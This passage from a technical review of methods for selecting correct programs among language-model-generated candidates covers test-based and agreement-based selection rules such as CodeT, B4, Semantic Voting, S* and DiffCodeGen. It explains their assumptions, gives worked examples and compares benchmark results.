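CodeT's choice depends on how often the model writes each kind of program. As the number of samples grows, a consensus set's share of the programs approaches the probability of that behaviour, so CodeT in effect compares probability × number of tests. If the correct behaviour has the largest product, CodeT's error rate falls exponentially towards zero. If some incorrect behaviour has a larger product, the error rate rises towards one. For example, suppose 20% of programs are correct and pass ten tests, while 30% share a misreading of the task and pass eight. The products are 2.0 and 2.4, so CodeT may still choose correctly by luck with five samples, but with a thousand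 it will almost certainly choose a program with the misreading.

To calculate the probability of an incorrect set, the proof assumes that each incorrect program passes or fails each test independently. Under that assumption, any particular wrong row is very rare once there are dozens of tests, so CodeT looks safe. A misreading that gives many programs the same row breaks the assumption. Chen, Hong and colleagues acknowledge that such misreadings can also raise *θ*₀. They suggest a larger *β*₀ in that case, which seems backwards, since a larger *β*₀ makes the formula assume a smaller *θ*₀.

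In the simulations, CodeT improved with more programs, MaxPass improved with more tests and got worse with more programs, and B4 did best throughout. B4's lead is not surprising, because the simulated matrices came from the model that B4 assumes.

### Exact inference and the limits of the matrix

B4 simplifies by treating programs with the same row as either all correct or all incorrect. Its own model allows a mixture, because an incorrect program may pass the same tests as a correct one by luck. The user also receives only one program, so what matters is the probability that that program is correct. If A, B and C have identical rows, A could be correct alone, with B, with C, or with both, but B4 scores only the case where all three are correct.

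In *When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection*, Cai (2026) derives a formula that adds up all such cases, then checks whether using it would change B4's choice. The initial data were 807 matrices, 497 of them from tasks in software repositories. The other 310 came from 155 CodeT function tasks, each used once with all its generated tests and once with only the tests that a reference program passes. The exact calculation selected the same programs as B4 in all 2,421 comparisons, one for each matrix under each of three default B4 settings.

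Cai then finalized the analysis before examining a separate archive of 1,345 matrices, each with 16 programs, from a system that revises code and tests together. Again, none of the 4,035 comparisons at default settings changed. Across a grid of 80 settings, 85 of 107,600 comparisons changed. Four of those changes raised success, five lowered it, and the rest made no difference. Cai is the study's only author and has not yet released the analysis code, but the formula also matched a brute-force enumeration of small matrices.

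So a more careful calculation from the same matrix is unlikely to help, partly because the candidates limit what selection can do. In 774 of the 1,345 matrices, no program passed the held-out tests, which the selection rules do not use. Another 156 matrices contained at least two programs that passed the held-out tests but had different results on the generated ones. If all of those programs were correct, they would violate B4's first assumption. However, each task had at most eight held-out tests, so some of the programs may be wrong.

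Cai also gives a construction in which the matrix cannot identify the correct programs, however many there are. An example could have two tasks, one clear and one usually misread, each with two generated tests.

| | Clear task | Misread task |
|---|---|---|
| Generated tests | Both correct | Both wrong |
| Correct programs | 96% | About 1% |
| Chance that an incorrect program passes each test | 50% | About 99% |
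| Programs that pass both tests | 97% | 97% |
| Programs that pass only test 1, only test 2, or neither | 1% each | 1% each |

The two tasks produce matrices with exactly the same distribution. The correct programs are among those that pass both tests in the clear task, but among the few that fail both in the misread task. A rule that uses only the matrix can't distinguish the two tasks, so any change that raises its success rate on one lowers it on the other. B4's default settings assign a very low probability to cases like the misread task, which is reasonable for most tasks but wrong for that one.

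### Partial agreement

CodeT and B4 put two programs in different sets if they disagree on any test, even a wrong one. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation*, Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026) call such rules hard and compare them with soft rules, which give credit for partial agreement. A soft version of CodeT replaces the number of programs in a set with a program's average similarity to all the candidates, where similarity is the share of tests on which two programs get the same result.

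They apply the same distinction to MaxPass. In their experiments, a model writes ten programs and ten test suites, each with several tests. Hard MaxPass counts only the suites that a program passes in full. Soft MaxPass averages the share of tests it passes in each suite, so it is close to MaxPass as defined above.

The theoretical argument for the soft estimate is that it has a higher signal-to-noise ratio, which Menet and colleagues define as the square of an estimate's average divided by its variance. Suppose two programs would agree on 80% of all the tests that a model might write, and each estimate uses ten of those tests. The soft estimate is the share of the ten on which the programs agree. Its average is 0.8 and its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 / 10 = 0.016, so its ratio is 40. The hard estimate is 1 if they agree on all ten and 0 otherwise. It equals 1 only 10.7% of the time, so its ratio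 is about 0.12. Under the general theorem, the soft ratio is at least *m*² times the hard one when there are *m* independent test suites.

Hard and soft MaxPass measure different things, so the less noisy estimate isn't automatically a better guide to correctness. Hard MaxPass had a slightly higher rank correlation with true correctness, but soft MaxPass tended to select correct programs more often, which Menet and colleagues attribute to its lower noise.

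They also compared MaxPass with MBR-exec, a rule based only on how many candidates behave alike. In theory, the two should do equally well if a model's programs and tests reflect the same interpretation of the task. MaxPass did better on every benchmark and with every model, so the expected outputs in the tests provided information that agreement among programs did not.

### Early results

In 2022, Chen and colleagues reported that CodeT raised pass@1 on HumanEval from 47.0% to 65.8% with code-davinci-002, then the strongest Codex model. The gains on other benchmarks were smaller.

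| Benchmark | Random sample | CodeT | At least one correct sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 47.0% | 65.8% | 92.1% |
| MBPP | 58.1% | 67.7% | 84.5% |
| APPS, introductory | 27.2% | 34.6% | 59.4% |
| APPS, competition | 1.8% | 2.2% | 12.1% |
| CodeContests | 0.7% | 2.1% | 13.9% |

MBPP consists of basic Python problems, while APPS and CodeContests draw on programming websites and competitions. The last column shows the highest score any selection rule could reach with 100 samples per problem for HumanEval and MBPP, 50 for APPS and 1,000 for CodeContests. On HumanEval, CodeT achieved 42% of the possible gain.

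Test quality mattered more than quantity. Programs from InCoder, a weaker model than code-davinci-002, scored 34.4% on MBPP when chosen using InCoder's own tests. Choosing from the same programs with code-davinci-002's tests raised the score to 50.3%. With about ten tests per problem, code-davinci-002 rose to 56.5% on HumanEval, half of the full gain.

Chen and colleagues examined the 53 of 164 HumanEval problems for which a smaller Codex model had generated a correct program, but not one in the top set. They attributed about 20% of these failures to ambiguous descriptions, missing corner cases and missing import statements. In the rest, the model had misinterpreted the description, an error that can give many programs the same row of test results.

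B4's 2024 results cover only problems with both correct and incorrect samples, since a selection rule makes no difference to the rest. Its figures are therefore not comparable with ordinary benchmark scores. The table uses one of the three reported B4 settings.

| Benchmark and model | Random | MaxPass | CodeT | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, CodeGen | 32.5% | 28.6% | 51.5% | 58.0% |
| HumanEval, Codex | 39.2% | 57.8% | 71.7% | 73.1% |
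| HumanEval, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 65.3% | 58.2% | 79.2% | 78.5% |
| APPS competition, Codex | 7.9% | 16.8% | 17.3% | 25.2% |

Chen, Hong and colleagues found an average relative improvement of 6% to 8% over CodeT, and 10% to 12% on problems where fewer than half the samples were correct. The "up to 50%" in the paper's abstract is also a relative improvement, from a pass@1 of 16.0% to 24.0% on the hard competition problems in APPS.

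### Results with newer models

Menet and colleagues tested the rules on three open-weight models from 2025: Qwen3-235B, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.1. These are much stronger than Codex but weaker than the best models of late 2026. The benchmarks were BigCodeBench-Hard, LeetCodeDataset (puzzle-style problems) and QiskitHumanEvalSim (tasks that use a quantum computing library). The results below are for Qwen3-235B with ten programs per task.

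| Benchmark | Random | B4 | Soft MaxPass | At least one of ten correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 27.4% | 33.2% | 35.4% | 46.4% |
| QiskitHumanEvalSim | 52.7% | 60.6% | 63.2% | 67.8% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 18.6% | 25.2% | 25.1% | 28.6% |

Soft MaxPass added between 6 and 10 points. It beat B4 on two benchmarks and roughly tied with it on the third, despite the theorem about MaxPass and the poor results from 2024. The theorem suggests this is because Menet and colleagues used ten programs and roughly 70 to 120 tests per task, while the B4 experiments used up to 100 programs. An incorrect program is much less likely to rank first by luck when there are few programs and many tests.

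Relative to the ceiling in the last column, soft MaxPass achieved 69% of the possible gain on QiskitHumanEvalSim and 65% on LeetCodeDataset, but only 42% on BigCodeBench-Hard. The study also reports the precision of Qwen3's test suites, which measures how far a pass can be trusted. It was much lower on BigCodeBench-Hard, at 41%, than on the other two benchmarks, at 73% and 74%.

The benefit also varied with the model. For GPT-OSS-120B, the soft version of CodeT raised pass@1 from 42.0% to 54.1% on QiskitHumanEvalSim, but only from 37.2% to 38.2% on BigCodeBench-Hard, even though a randomly chosen program there was wrong almost two thirds of the time. A high error rate leaves room for improvement, but the tests have to be good enough to distinguish correct programs from wrong ones.

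Selection also takes computing time, because every program has to run on every test. In one experiment with 143 tasks, ten rounds and five repetitions, Menet and colleagues needed 12 hours and 42 minutes to generate the programs and tests with Qwen3-235B, and 21 hours and 32 minutes to run the programs on the tests. Doubling both the programs and the tests would quadruple the number of runs.

Evidence from outside the matrix can improve on these rules. *ExPairT-LLM* (2025) describes a method in which a language model compares candidate programs in pairs, and reports an average pass@1 13.0% above B4's and 16.6% above CodeT's. The comparison favours the new method because it used OpenAI's o1-mini as the judge, while CodeT and B4 were limited to the tests that came with an older collection of programs. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the method and how much from the stronger model.

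### Selecting patches for software repositories

In a software repository, a candidate is usually a patch, a set of changes to existing code. The task is often to fix a reported bug. A model can write a reproduction test, which should fail on the original code and pass once the bug is fixed. The project's existing tests serve as regression tests, which check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. Running each patch on both kinds of test gives a pass matrix with patches as rows.

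Several systems on the SWE-bench leaderboards have used such matrices, according to *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025). Agentless-Mini, which solved 41.2% of SWE-bench Verified, groups patches that pass the same reproduction tests, much as CodeT does. Codev scores patches mainly by their results on generated test scripts and regression tests. Zencoder instead asked a language model, o3-mini, to choose among the patches of four agents, and solved 70%. These percentages measure whole systems with different underlying models, so they can't be used to rank the selection methods.

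Grouping patches by their text instead of their test results can bias selection against patches that include tests. *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (2026) describes this problem in a selector that took a majority vote over patches. Test code varies more than the code of the fix, so the selector put patches with the same fix but different tests in separate groups, which lost to larger groups of patches without tests. The solution was to group patches by the fix alone and then prefer those with tests inside each group.

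Generated tests often fail to separate repository patches. In 178 of the 497 repository matrices that Cai examined (36%), every patch had the same row, so no rule could use the tests to choose between them. This happened in only 9 of the 155 function tasks (6%) when all their generated tests were used. Some of the difference arises because the repository tasks had at most ten candidates, while the function tasks had 100. Identical rows can also mean that all the patches are equally good, but a reproduction test typically checks only one bug, and many patches that pass it may still differ elsewhere.

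To estimate the benefit of better tests, researchers need to know what a perfect selector would achieve and how well tests judge individual patches. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 nano to write eight patches for each task in SWE-bench Verified. It counts a task as solvable if any of the eight passes the hidden tests, but warns that this measures the pool of patches and is not a deployable selection rule. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) provides 27,749 correct and 54,830 incorrect patches for evaluating the tests themselves, covering 619 tasks in ten programming languages. A generated test should accept the correct patches and reject the others. The labels come from the benchmarks' official tests, so faults in those tests can make the labels wrong.

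Menet and colleagues estimated the value of perfect tests by running MiniMax-M2.7 on SWE-bench Verified, once with only its own tests and once with the benchmark's hidden tests. The hidden tests raised the share of solved tasks by 5.3 percentage points. They also cite a study in which access to such information raised GPT-5's success rate on SWE-bench Live from 30% to 75%. Both differences probably overstate what better generated tests could achieve, because hidden tests can reveal unstated requirements like those OpenAI's audit found.

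### How much gain remains for strong models

Selection matters only for tasks where some candidates are correct and others are not. If *m* is the share of such mixed tasks, *r* the chance that a random candidate in them is correct, and *s* the chance that the selected one is correct, then the gain in pass@1 is

*m* × (*s* − *r*).

A better model usually has fewer mixed tasks, because all its candidates are correct on more tasks. It also has a higher *r* on the tasks that remain mixed. In the B4 experiments on HumanEval, CodeT gained 32.5 points on Codex's mixed tasks, where *r* was 39.2%, and 13.9 points on DeepSeek-Coder's, where *r* was 65.3%. If only a tenth of all tasks were mixed, a gain of 13.9 points on them would add 1.4 points overall. When the first sample is right on 95% of tasks, no selection rule can add more than 5 points.

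Results from programs that Qwen3-235B had revised using its own tests show the same pattern. On LeetCodeDataset, Menet and colleagues found that choosing among all ten versions with soft MaxPass raised pass@1 from 72.1% for the last revision to 73.4%. The gain was larger on QiskitHumanEvalSim, from 56.2% to 60.8%. The ten versions were not independent samples, so choosing among separately generated programs may produce different gains.

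The gain can also be negative. When *r* is high, a random choice is usually correct, and a rule that relies on poor tests can do worse. On DeepSeek-Coder's mixed HumanEval problems, MaxPass chose a correct program 58.2% of the time, while a random choice would have been correct 65.3% of the time.

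## Comparing candidate programs with one another

The expected output is the least reliable part of a generated test, and some selection methods don't use it. They run every candidate program on the same inputs and compare the outputs. Engineers have long used this technique, called differential testing, to find bugs in compilers and database systems, as He, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*. If two programs return different outputs for the same input and only one output is acceptable, at least one of the programs has a bug. Choosing between them requires the same assumption as CodeT, that correct programs tend to agree while incorrect ones fail in different ways.

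### Exact clusters

*Functional Overlap Reranking for Neural Code Generation* (To, Nguyen and Bui, 2023) describes a simple version of this idea used in AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 system for programming competitions. A separate model wrote test inputs. AlphaCode ran the candidate programs on them, grouped those whose outputs matched on every input, and ranked the groups by size.

These clusters keep information that CodeT's consensus sets lose. Suppose a test's expected output for [1,2,3,4] is 2.5, but one candidate returns 2 and another returns 3. Both fail, so CodeT may put them in the same set, but AlphaCode's method separates them because their outputs differ.

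A difference on a single input splits a cluster, and generated inputs often include cases that the task doesn't define. For example, a request for the median of a list may not specify the result for an empty list. One correct candidate might return nothing, another might return 0, and a third might raise an error. A single empty list among fifty inputs then splits the correct programs into three clusters, and wrong programs that all behave the same way can form the largest cluster even if the correct programs outnumber them.

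### Credit for partial agreement

A softer rule scores each candidate by its average agreement with the others. If there are *N* candidates and *a*(*i*, *j*) is the share of inputs on which programs *i* and *j* return the same output, the score of program *i* is

*S*(*i*) = (1 / (*N* − 1)) × Σ *a*(*i*, *j*), summed over every other program *j*.

The next table shows five candidates for the median task. Two of them contain the same bug.

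| Candidate | [3,1,2] | [5,9,1] | [1,4,2,3] | [2,8,2] | Cluster size | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.375 |
| Takes the lower middle value | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.3125 |
| Removes duplicates first | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 1 | 0.3125 |
| Does not sort | 1 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Does not sort (another copy) | 1 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 0.25 |

The largest exact cluster contains the two programs that don't sort, but the correct program has the highest average agreement. It matches two of the other candidates on three of the four inputs and the other two on none, so its average is (0.75 + 0.75 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.375. Agreement is counted input by input, so a buggy program still adds to the correct program's score on inputs where its bug doesn't change the output.

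The numbers don't establish which choice is right, though. If the user had wanted the middle value of the list in its original order, such as the middle reading in a time series, the two programs that don't sort would be correct, and selecting by average agreement would pick a wrong one.

Several methods use this score or a close variant. MBR-Exec (2022) is named after "minimum Bayes risk", the principle of choosing the option with the lowest expected loss, which here means the least disagreement with the other samples. *Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Yi and Zhu, 2026) implements it by counting, for each input, how many other candidates behave the same way, and adding up the counts. Functional majority voting, from *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (Launer, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026), uses the same sum but first discards every candidate that crashes, times out or returns output in an invalid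 format on any input.

SRank, the method of To and colleagues, starts from clusters instead of individual programs. It computes the overlap *I*ᵢⱼ, the share of inputs on which clusters *i* and *j* return the same output, and scores each cluster as

*R*ᵢ = Σ *I*ᵢⱼ × *V*ⱼ, summed over all clusters *j*.

*V*ⱼ can be the size of cluster *j*. The sum is then a program's total agreement with all candidates, including itself, so *R*ᵢ = 1 + (*N* − 1) × *S*(*i*), and the ranking is the same as under average agreement. In the example, the correct program scores 2.5 and the cluster of two scores 2. The full version of SRank also counts the generated tests that each cluster passes, so it needs expected outputs.

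To and colleagues measured how much the overlap improves on cluster size. On HumanEval, adding it raised pass@1 for all six models, by 1.6 to 6.4 points. On a cleaned version of MBPP, the change ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 2.3. With programs from Codex, cluster size alone gave 59.4% on HumanEval, and adding the overlap gave 65.8%, the same as CodeT. Adding the expected outputs as well, as full SRank does, raised the result to 69.7%.

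*Divide-and-Conquer Meets Consensus* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger difference between hard and soft rules. It presents FunCoder, a system that breaks a task into smaller functions and selects a version of each by average agreement. With GPT-3.5 and 11 candidates, FunCoder solved 78.7% of HumanEval without selection, 75.0% with exact clustering, 80.5% with generated tests and 85.4% with average agreement. Eleven candidates can easily split into clusters of one or two programs, so choosing the largest cluster is close to guessing.

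Launer and colleagues tested functional majority voting on a recent version of LiveCodeBench with 64 candidates per problem. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, voting raised pass@1 from 30.8% to 41.2%. At least one candidate was correct on 48.9% of problems, so voting achieved 57% of the possible gain. However, the experiment used the benchmark's own test inputs, which are valid for the task and meant to expose bugs. Model-generated inputs may distinguish between the candidates less well.

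### Exceptions, timeouts and the choice of rule

Jiang and colleagues' own method, Semantic Voting, counts failures as part of a program's behaviour. For each candidate and input, the system records the returned value (with decimals rounded to six places), the type of exception (without its message), or a timeout after five seconds. Programs with identical outcomes on all inputs form a cluster. The system returns the shortest program from the largest cluster that has no failures, or from the largest cluster overall if every cluster has a failure.

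Preferring clusters without failures can select the wrong program. If the right response to an empty list is to raise an error, one candidate that returns 0 would still be chosen over 49 that raise the error.

Jiang and colleagues compared Semantic Voting with MBR-Exec and with weighted voting, which weights each candidate's vote by the share of inputs it handles without an error. All three rules used the same recorded outcomes. The experiments ran three Gemini models at three levels of reasoning effort on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which extend HumanEval and MBPP with many more tests. Each task had 50 candidates. Semantic Voting did not differ significantly from either alternative in any of the 18 combinations of model, reasoning level and benchmark. The differences ranged from −0.8 to +0.6 points against weighted voting and from −0.6 to +1.2 points against MBR-Exec.

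Large clusters explain this result. If one cluster contains more than half of the candidates, its output is the majority output on every input, so no program outside it can have a higher average agreement. The typical largest cluster held 38 to 48 of the 50 candidates, which left little room for the rules to choose differently. On average, Semantic Voting missed an available correct candidate in only 1.8% of HumanEval+ tasks and 2.7% of MBPP+ tasks. FunCoder's results with GPT-3.5 suggest that the choice of rule matters more with fewer candidates and a weaker model.

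The paper's headline figure, a lead of 19 to 52 points over majority voting, is weak evidence that Semantic Voting selects better programs. The majority-voting baseline discards every candidate that fails on any generated input. Semantic Voting also prefers candidates without failures, so the two differ mainly on tasks where every candidate fails on at least one input, often because the task doesn't cover one of the inputs. On those tasks the baseline returns no program, which counts as a wrong answer. Returning the first candidate that parses is a more informative baseline. On MBPP+, Semantic Voting's pass@1 was between 1.9 points lower and 0.6 points higher than that baseline's.

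### Finding inputs that separate candidates

No rule can distinguish programs that return the same outputs on every input tested, so the choice of inputs limits all of these methods. Jiang and colleagues kept the candidates fixed and changed only the source of the inputs. In their preferred method, a model first lists ten categories, such as "an empty list" or "a sorted list with duplicates", and then writes five inputs for each. The table gives pass@1 on HumanEval+ with Semantic Voting.

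| Source of inputs | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, by category | 99.3% | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Model, directly | 97.8% | 95.8% | 94.5% |
| Random values | 94.2% | 89.4% | 93.9% |
| Examples in the task description | 95.0% | 86.6% | 90.9% |

In this table, the choice of inputs changed the results by up to 10.6 points, while the three aggregation rules stayed within 1.4 points of one another for any given input source. Most of the benefit came from having a model write the inputs; listing categories first added only 0.6 to 1.5 points. The number of inputs mattered less. In a separate experiment with Gemini 3 Flash, pass@1 was 95.1% with five inputs, 96.3% with ten and 97.0% with fifty.

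**S\*.** These inputs are written without looking at the candidates. S*, which Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) present in a paper of the same name, looks for inputs on which particular candidates differ. Its selection stage has four steps:

1. A model writes a set of inputs, and the system clusters the candidates by their outputs.
2. For each pair of clusters, the system takes one program from each and asks a model for inputs that should distinguish them.
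3. It runs both programs on those inputs and shows the outputs to a model, which picks the better program. That program's cluster gets a point.
4. The system returns a random program from the cluster with the most points.

The comparison uses the programs' real outputs, so the model doesn't have to predict what either program will do. The drawback is the number of comparisons. With *k* clusters there are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, so four clusters need 6 comparisons, but sixteen programs that all behave differently need 120.

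Li and colleagues tested S* with 12 models on LiveCodeBench, generating 16 candidates per problem. S* raised the share of problems solved by GPT-4o mini from 40.9% to 61.3%, and by o1-mini, an early reasoning model, from 76.5% to 85.3%. On CodeContests, o1-mini improved from 32.7% to 48.5%, and at least one candidate was correct on 58.2% of problems. These gains include the effect of an earlier stage in which the model debugs each candidate for up to two rounds using the public tests, the worked examples that come with a competition problem.

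A separate experiment tested only the selection stage, using eight candidates per problem and a different set of LiveCodeBench problems. Every method started from the candidates that had passed the public tests.

| Selection method | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | GPT-4o mini | QwQ-32B-Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 42.3% | 54.6% | 54.1% | 64.3% |
| Generated tests | 42.3% | 57.8% | 55.2% | 65.9% |
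| Model as judge, no execution | 42.3% | 55.5% | 56.3% | 68.6% |
| S* selection | 44.5% | 58.3% | 57.3% | 69.7% |

S* selection scored an average of 3.6 points higher than a random choice, and about two points higher than generated tests or a judge that only reads the code. The four figures for generated tests in Li and colleagues' table average 55.3%, which is 1.5 points above a random choice. The paper prints this average as 53.1% and therefore concludes that generated tests brought no improvement. Each experiment was run once, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

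**DiffCodeGen.** He and colleagues replace the model with a fuzzer, a program that feeds automatically generated inputs to another program. A coverage-guided fuzzer records which parts of the code each input reaches, keeps the inputs that reach something new, and mutates them to produce more. DiffCodeGen generates 18 candidates, picks one of them as a reference, and fuzzes it for one minute. It then runs all 18 on the collected inputs and calculates the distance between each pair of programs:

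*d*(*i*, *j*) = (inputs on which *i* and *j* behave differently) / (inputs on which both produced a result).

A standard clustering algorithm starts with every program in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters with the smallest average distance between them until only two remain. DiffCodeGen returns the medoid of the larger cluster, which is the program with the smallest total distance to the others in it. Forcing the candidates into two clusters made little difference in one experiment with GPT-4.1 nano, where it scored 54.4%, five problems more than the 53.4% from taking the medoid of all the candidates.

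For complete programs that read text, selecting a candidate needs no model calls. For a single function, a model has to write a fuzz driver, which converts the fuzzer's random bytes into valid arguments. This step worked for 92% to 97% of functions. When it fails, the system returns the reference candidate.

On LiveCodeBench, DiffCodeGen raised pass@1 from 64.6% to 73.2% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 88.5% to 91.2% for GPT-5 nano. The next table compares DiffCodeGen with other methods on the same 511 problems. The S* variant works without public tests. The last column gives Li and colleagues' own majority-voting results, which used 16 candidates and inputs from GPT-4o mini.

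| Model | One sample | Majority vote | S* variant | DiffCodeGen | Majority vote (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 29.4% | 37.5% | 35.6% | 38.9% | 40.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 44.8% | 50.8% | 46.1% | 47.9% | 50.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 47.4% | 45.5% | 44.2% | 54.0% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.9% | 46.6% | 47.7% | 54.4% | 46.6% |

In He and colleagues' experiments, DiffCodeGen beat the other methods on three of these four models. It beats Li and colleagues' majority vote only on GPT-4o mini. He and colleagues had each model write its own inputs for the baselines, which may explain part of the gap.

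The case for DiffCodeGen is stronger on running time and token use. With Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, DiffCodeGen completed the whole benchmark in 47 minutes, compared with 2.7 hours for majority voting. With GPT-4o mini, it took 22 minutes, compared with 9.9 hours for the S* variant. On the 7B model, DiffCodeGen used 1.1 million input tokens, majority voting 6.9 million and the S* variant 27.2 million. Fuzzing each of the 511 problems for a minute still takes about eight and a half hours of processor time, which the researchers spread over a machine with 128 threads.

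Fuzzing only one candidate also has a weakness. The program that takes the lower middle value can be a single line:

```python
return sorted(numbers)[(len(numbers) - 1) // 2]
```

Lists of odd and even length both run this whole line. If this program is the reference, an even-length list reaches no new code, so the fuzzer may discard it and lose the inputs that would expose the misreading. He and colleagues argue that the choice of reference shouldn't matter much because all the candidates are meant to do the same thing, but the comparison is supposed to test whether they do.

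### Settling a disagreement

An input on which two candidate programs give different outputs doesn't show which one is right, so that has to be decided another way. A majority vote among the candidates requires no extra work, but it gives the wrong result when the majority is wrong.

A model can judge the candidates instead. In an experiment by He and colleagues, judgements by GPT-4.1 mini replaced DiffCodeGen's clustering, and the judge was given the same inputs and outputs. When GPT-4.1 nano had written the programs, scoring each candidate from 1 to 10 raised pass@1 from 46.4% to 50.9%. When GPT-4.1 mini or GPT-5 nano had written them, scoring made no difference. The judge was stronger than GPT-4.1 nano, so it could apply knowledge that the weaker model lacked. A judge that is no better than the model that wrote the candidates is likely to misinterpret the task in the same way, even when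 it is given the outputs. Judging also used many tokens, with 14 million per run of the benchmark for scoring and 100 million for comparing candidates in pairs.

A user can choose among the candidate programs without reading any code. The system shows the user an input and the competing outputs, such as 2 and 2.5 for the median of [1,2,3,4], and the user picks the correct one. That answer eliminates every candidate that returned something else, even if nearly all of them did. If each question separates at least two of the remaining clusters, *k* clusters need at most *k* − 1 questions. This is the only one of these methods that asks the user directly what the program should do, but the system must find an input on which the candidates differ, and the user must be able to work out the correct output.

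Sometimes a trusted program already exists, for instance when a model has rewritten old code to make it faster or translated it into another language. *DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) presents a tool for this case. A model writes a generator that turns random bytes into valid inputs, such as sorted lists for a binary search. The tool checks that the generator runs and that the reference program accepts its inputs, and prompts the model to repair the generator if either check fails. It then fuzzes both programs together, so that a branch in either one can guide the search, until it has 1,000 different inputs or a minute has passed. The similarity score is the share of inputs on which the two programs return the same output or both fail.

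Dristi and Dwyer tested DIFUZZI on 500 pairs of Python and Java programs, using agreement on the benchmarks' test suites as the true similarity. DIFUZZI's scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with true similarity, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. The best of three language models that judged similarity by reading the code reached 0.86. Among pairs of separately written programs that were not equivalent, DIFUZZI found a difference in 92%, and the three models reported one in 82%, 75% and 51%. Every difference DIFUZZI reports is real, because it has run both programs on the input. It found no difference in the other 8%, so a perfect score doesn't prove equivalence. A reference program also has to be correct, since a faithful translation will reproduce its bugs.

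### When incorrect programs agree

Correct programs can disagree when a task allows several answers. If a function may return any two numbers in a list that add up to a target, two correct candidates can return different pairs, and grouping programs by identical output will separate them. Programs that use random numbers or the current time can also give different outputs from one run to the next.

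The other half, that incorrect programs differ, is stronger than necessary. For a given task and set of inputs, let *q*₀ be the probability that a candidate behaves correctly and *q*₁ the probability of the most common incorrect behaviour. As with CodeT, the result becomes nearly certain as the number of candidates grows: the largest cluster is the correct one if *q*₀ > *q*₁ and an incorrect one if *q*₀ < *q*₁. Correct programs can therefore form the largest cluster without a majority, for example with 30% of the candidates if no single incorrect behaviour accounts for more than 20%.

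If all the incorrect candidates share one misreading, a 40% chance that each candidate is correct is not enough to reliably make the correct cluster the largest. The table gives the probability that it is the largest in that case.

| Chance that a candidate is correct | 1 candidate | 5 candidates | 25 candidates | 101 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 68% | 85% | 98% |
| 40% | 40% | 32% | 15% | 2% |

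When a wrong behaviour is the most common one on a task, every extra candidate makes the result worse. With many candidates, pass@1 therefore approaches the share of tasks on which the correct behaviour is the most common. The share of tasks with at least one correct candidate can be much higher.

With average agreement, no program can score higher than a correct one if the correct output is the most common one on every input. This holds even if hardly any candidate is correct on all the inputs, so the rule handles scattered errors well. It also fails under a shared misreading, because the wrong output is then the most common one on the inputs the misreading affects.

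Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *UCoder*, state a theorem that seems to offer more. Suppose that *n* candidates are independent samples, that at least *k* of them are correct with probability 1 − *δ* or more, and that any two incorrect programs return the same output on a single test with probability at most *p*. If the number of tests *T* is at least log(*n*/*k*) / (−log *p*), the largest cluster contains only correct programs with probability at least

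1 − *δ* − *n*² × *p*^*T*.

The last term is roughly the chance that some pair of incorrect programs agrees on every test. For 128 candidates and *p* = 0.5, the term exceeds 1 with fewer than 14 tests, so the guarantee is meaningless even if the stated minimum is met. With 21 tests, the term falls below 1%.

But *p*^*T* is the right probability only if agreement on one test is independent of agreement on the others, which isn't among the theorem's stated assumptions. As in the analysis of CodeT, a shared misreading breaks this independence, because the programs then agree on every input. Suppose two incorrect candidates have a 10% chance of sharing one misreading, and otherwise have an independent 50% chance of agreeing on each test. Their chance of agreeing on a single test is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. The formula gives 0.55^100, or about 10⁻²⁶, as their chance of agreeing on all of 100 tests,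 but the real chance is about 10%, and more tests won't reduce it below that. The theorem's assumption also covers only pairs of incorrect programs, so it doesn't rule out an incorrect program that matches the correct ones on every test and joins their cluster.

To and colleagues checked the premise on HumanEval by calculating how often two randomly chosen candidates are both incorrect and agree on a given share of inputs. Agreement below 10% was by far the most common, and agreement above 70% occurred in only about 3% of pairs. This supports the premise on average across tasks, but each vote compares candidates for a single task. If 87% of the candidates shared one wrong behaviour on 4% of tasks, and nothing similar happened on the others, pairs with that shared behaviour would also make up about 3% of all pairs (0.04 × 0.87²), and the vote would fail on each of those tasks.

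Jiang and colleagues found signs of this kind of concentration. Across the 18 combinations, Semantic Voting failed to select an available correct program 119 times. These errors fell on only 52 tasks, and 34 of those tasks had errors in more than one combination. Chance errors would be spread over more tasks. In 88 of the 119 cases, the program the model writes by always taking the most probable next token was correct, so the vote replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

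Launer and colleagues used agreement as a training signal, rewarding Qwen3-4B-Instruct for programs whose outputs matched the consensus of its own samples. In the run with 128 samples per problem, the average success rate rose from 30.8% to 36.9%, but the share of problems with at least one correct program among 64 fell from 48.9% to 45.0%. That drop is within the run's margin of error, though all four training runs showed one. Launer and colleagues attribute the decline to substantial agreement among incorrect programs, which led the training to reward the model's common mistakes.

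## Rejecting every candidate when agreement is too weak

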